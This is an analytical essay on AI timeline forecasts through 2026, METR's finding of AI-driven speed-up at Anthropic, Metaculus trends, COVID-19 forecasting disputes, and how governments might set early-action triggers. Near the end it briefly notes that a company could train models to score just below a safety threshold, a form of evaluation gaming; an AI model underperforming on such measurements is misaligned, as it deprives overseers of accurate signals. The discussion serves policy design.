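| 16 August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

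The dates for August and earlier are medians. In November, all the forecasters said only that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's revised task suite, added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

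These reasons overlap because the forecasters used Claude Opus 4.6 as a new data point, as partial support for the faster doubling time and as a reason to lower the threshold, even though METR's estimate of its time horizon was very imprecise. They also cited other evidence, such as the annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release.

In August the group wrote that its dates had not changed much. Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by about seven months and Lifland's by about five. Part of this shift could come from the wording of the forecast rather than new evidence, because the forecasters had not previously agreed whether to account for government action that slows AI down.

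All three then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because events were following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its pace, which pointed to mid-2027. Lifland allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025 and thought it had worked well. Halstead cut his modeled chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland and colleagues record that he expected unknown factors to push the median later, but such factors can also speed things up, as happened in November.

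### November's surprise

METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI alone had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

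They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
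| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

When the forecasters also required the model's runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later because those runs were growing more slowly. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

METR's report alone should not have produced this change if the forecasters trusted their August model. To bring a 4% chance above 50%, evidence must be more than 24 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. We can read METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace as a 90% interval with a bell-shaped error on a log scale. On that reading, METR's estimate is about 25 times as probable if the true pace was 1.9 times the old one as if there was no speed-up, which is strong evidence that Anthropic had sped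 up. But the estimate is only twice as probable at 1.9 times the old pace as at 1.4 times, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic had sped up.

The forecasters could still be right to move further, because the 4% did not account for the possibility that the model itself was wrong. They concluded that it was wrong and looked for the fault, but reached no firm answer. The February 2027 date is the least convincing in the table because it comes from the few runs that happened to match the new estimate, in a model they had just concluded was wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

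### Hidden evidence and late updates

Critics objected that outsiders could not check the evidence behind the change. One sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed forecasters, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Naam calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the strongest evidence while saying that AI may soon double its pace of progress, and wants AI companies to compete on transparency.

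METR's conclusion may still be right despite the redactions, because its researchers saw what readers could not. They had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports their view that the public version understated the acceleration. But an outsider has to judge METR's reliability rather than the evidence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it depends on them for access and accepts free use of their models. In the Bayesian example, an outsider should treat the redacted finding as a reading with a larger σ, and so revise their forecast less than METR's staff did.

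thezvi makes the opposite complaint, that the forecasters should have moved months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster pace all year, so on this view METR merely confirmed what an attentive reader already knew. The August update supports him to some extent. Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, yet his adjustments still made the forecast later overall.

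However, a company about to sell shares has reasons to exaggerate its progress, and METR had no such stake. It was reasonable for the forecasters to move their dates a little on Anthropic's word and further once outsiders had looked at the data. thezvi thinks they moved too late and then slightly too far. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make that revision now, so a good forecaster's revisions should go in either direction about equally often. A run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that she is updating too late. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast earlier three times in 2026. This is weak evidence that they adjust too slowly, because three moves would all go the same way one time in four if each direction were equally likely, and their previous large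 move was to a later date.

### Metaculus over the same period

Metaculus's forecasters moved the other way, toward a later date. Their question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, one that passes a fixed set of tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast had earlier moved to January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the forecast in early 2020. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 21 October 2027. By 20 June 2026 Metaculus showed 23 June 2028, and by late July, the latest value known, 23 August 2028.

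A forecast date can move later even if forecasters don't think AI is progressing more slowly. When an event fails to happen, that rules out the early part of the forecast, and the median of what remains moves later. In February 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by Christmas that year. Once Christmas had passed without it, the new median should have been at the old 62.5th percentile, around 2029. The median in July 2026 was earlier than that. The 75th percentile stayed at March 2032, although the passage of time alone should have pushed it back by years. So the forecasters had become more optimistic about the pace of progress, even though their published date had moved ten months later.

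Metaculus and the AI Futures Project were also forecasting different milestones, and the July figure predates METR's report on Anthropic.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

A client who has seen these dates change may wonder whether to act on forecasts at all. Two groups of researchers argued over this in 2020.

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, groupthink and selective reporting. In one of their examples, a model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. They were also concerned about decisions based on such forecasts. Hospitals that cleared their wards for a surge postponed other patients' care, and lockdowns harmed health and livelihoods in ways that epidemic models left out.

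Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that a forecast's accuracy was the wrong thing to argue about. The number of people an epidemic kills is *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A common model of such a quantity is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x above a minimum m

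If death tolls from epidemics follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, a value chosen for illustration, half of all epidemics kill fewer than 1.8 times the minimum toll, but the average toll is 6 times the minimum, and the deadliest 1% of epidemics cause 46% of all deaths. A forecast of the typical toll can therefore be right almost every time and still leave a country unprepared for the deadliest epidemics. For this reason, Taleb and colleagues wanted governments to act against a spreading disease early, while acting was still cheap, without waiting for a reliable estimate of the final toll.

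The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues also wanted forecasters to give whole distributions instead of single numbers. Their examples show that some prominent forecasts failed badly, but the Forecast Hub's ensemble beat its baseline for deaths, so "failed" is too sweeping a description of the field. The two sides still disagree about the downsides of acting. Ioannidis and colleagues insist that anyone who considers the worst case for the disease must also consider the worst case for the response. Taleb's argument is strongest for brief early measures whose downsides are limited, such as screening travellers. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether to extend a lockdown into its sixth month.

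### Acting before the limit

Suppose a measure takes time L to work and the quantity doubles every D. The quantity will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the measure has any effect, so the decision-maker must act when:

Current level = limit / 2^(L/D)

Great Britain had about 5,000 critical-care beds in 2020. Suppose a lockdown takes 12 days to reduce demand for them, because people infected before it are still falling ill. For AI, suppose the limit is the Automated Coder and a government needs 12 months to set up inspections of AI companies. The coding uplift figures come from Lifland and colleagues, who put the level for an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus 1 is 19.

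| Case | Doubling time | Growth before the measure works | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-care patients | 3 days | 16-fold | 313 patients |
| Critical-care patients | 4 days | 8-fold | 625 patients |
| Coding uplift | 5 months | 5.3-fold | Uplift of 4.6 |
| Coding uplift | 3.5 months | 10.8-fold | Uplift of 2.8 |

In the first row, the government has to close the country while 94% of its critical-care beds are still free of COVID-19 patients. Delays in the data also add to L. If the hospital figures are three days old, the growth factor becomes 32 and the government must act when those figures show 156 patients.

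If Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold uplift is right, uplift would reach the threshold of 2.8 in November 2026 and the threshold of 4.6 in May 2027. If the inspections took two years to set up, the government should have started when uplift was 1.7, which is already below his estimate. Uplift is also much harder to measure than the number of hospital patients. Estimates range from 1.04 to 4, so a government could not tell whether it had weeks or years left.

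The rule assumes a constant doubling time. If growth is speeding up, the decision-maker has to act sooner, and a cautious one would use the fastest plausible rate instead of the central estimate. If the November forecasts are right and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July 2027, a year-long measure that has to be ready by then would need to have started by July 2026.

### The price of a false alarm

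Acting early means acting on weak evidence, so some alarms will be false. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of B, it pays for itself when the probability of that loss is above C/B. A measure that costs £1 billion and would prevent a £20 billion loss is worth taking at any probability above 5%. At exactly 5%, a government would act twenty times on average for each disaster it prevented, spending £20 billion to save £20 billion, and nineteen of the twenty alarms would be false.

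A critic could call each of those nineteen false alarms a forecasting failure. They would also do harm that C does not include, because people who have shut their shops twice for nothing may ignore the next order. Pausing AI development over a false alarm would delay useful products and could let a competitor that did not pause take the lead.

Governments can lower C by splitting the response into stages. In an epidemic, ordering test kits and surveying spare beds wastes little money if the virus disappears. For AI, a government could recruit inspectors and draft the legal powers to pause training, but leave those powers unused until there is more evidence. Preparing early also shortens L, so the government can wait longer before taking the expensive step. thezvi similarly advises making plans that work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and don't collapse if it takes much longer.

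### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A government that waits until the threshold is reached before discussing what to do adds the length of the discussion to L. It can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a *trigger*, a measured value at which it will take a stated action. In Imperial's Report 9 simulations, for example, restrictions started and stopped at set weekly counts of critical-care cases.

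People also choose a limit more fairly before they know whom it will hurt. Once the measured value is close to the limit, a company about to release a product or a minister facing an election has a reason to dispute the measurement.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a trigger of this kind, and the events of November show how much such a rule has to specify. METR's interval included values above and below the threshold, and Sam McCandlish promised Anthropic's own assessment in the coming weeks. Anthropic would have to act if the threshold were crossed, but it also controls most of the evidence and publishes its own interpretation of the rule.

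A better trigger would specify which outside body makes the measurement and whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. If a false alarm is much less harmful than a late response, the upper end should count. The rule could require two readings in a row to avoid acting on noise, but L must then include the wait for the second reading. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and readings are three months apart, the threshold would have to be about a third lower.

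A trigger can also fail because its proxy stops being a reliable measure. A company could train its models to score just below a threshold, or the publisher could replace the test, as METR did twice in 2026. The agreement should therefore specify when to review the trigger and who may change it. Reviewing it every six months, and publishing the reasons for any change before the next reading, would let forecasters correct a bad measure without letting anyone move the threshold because they dislike the result.
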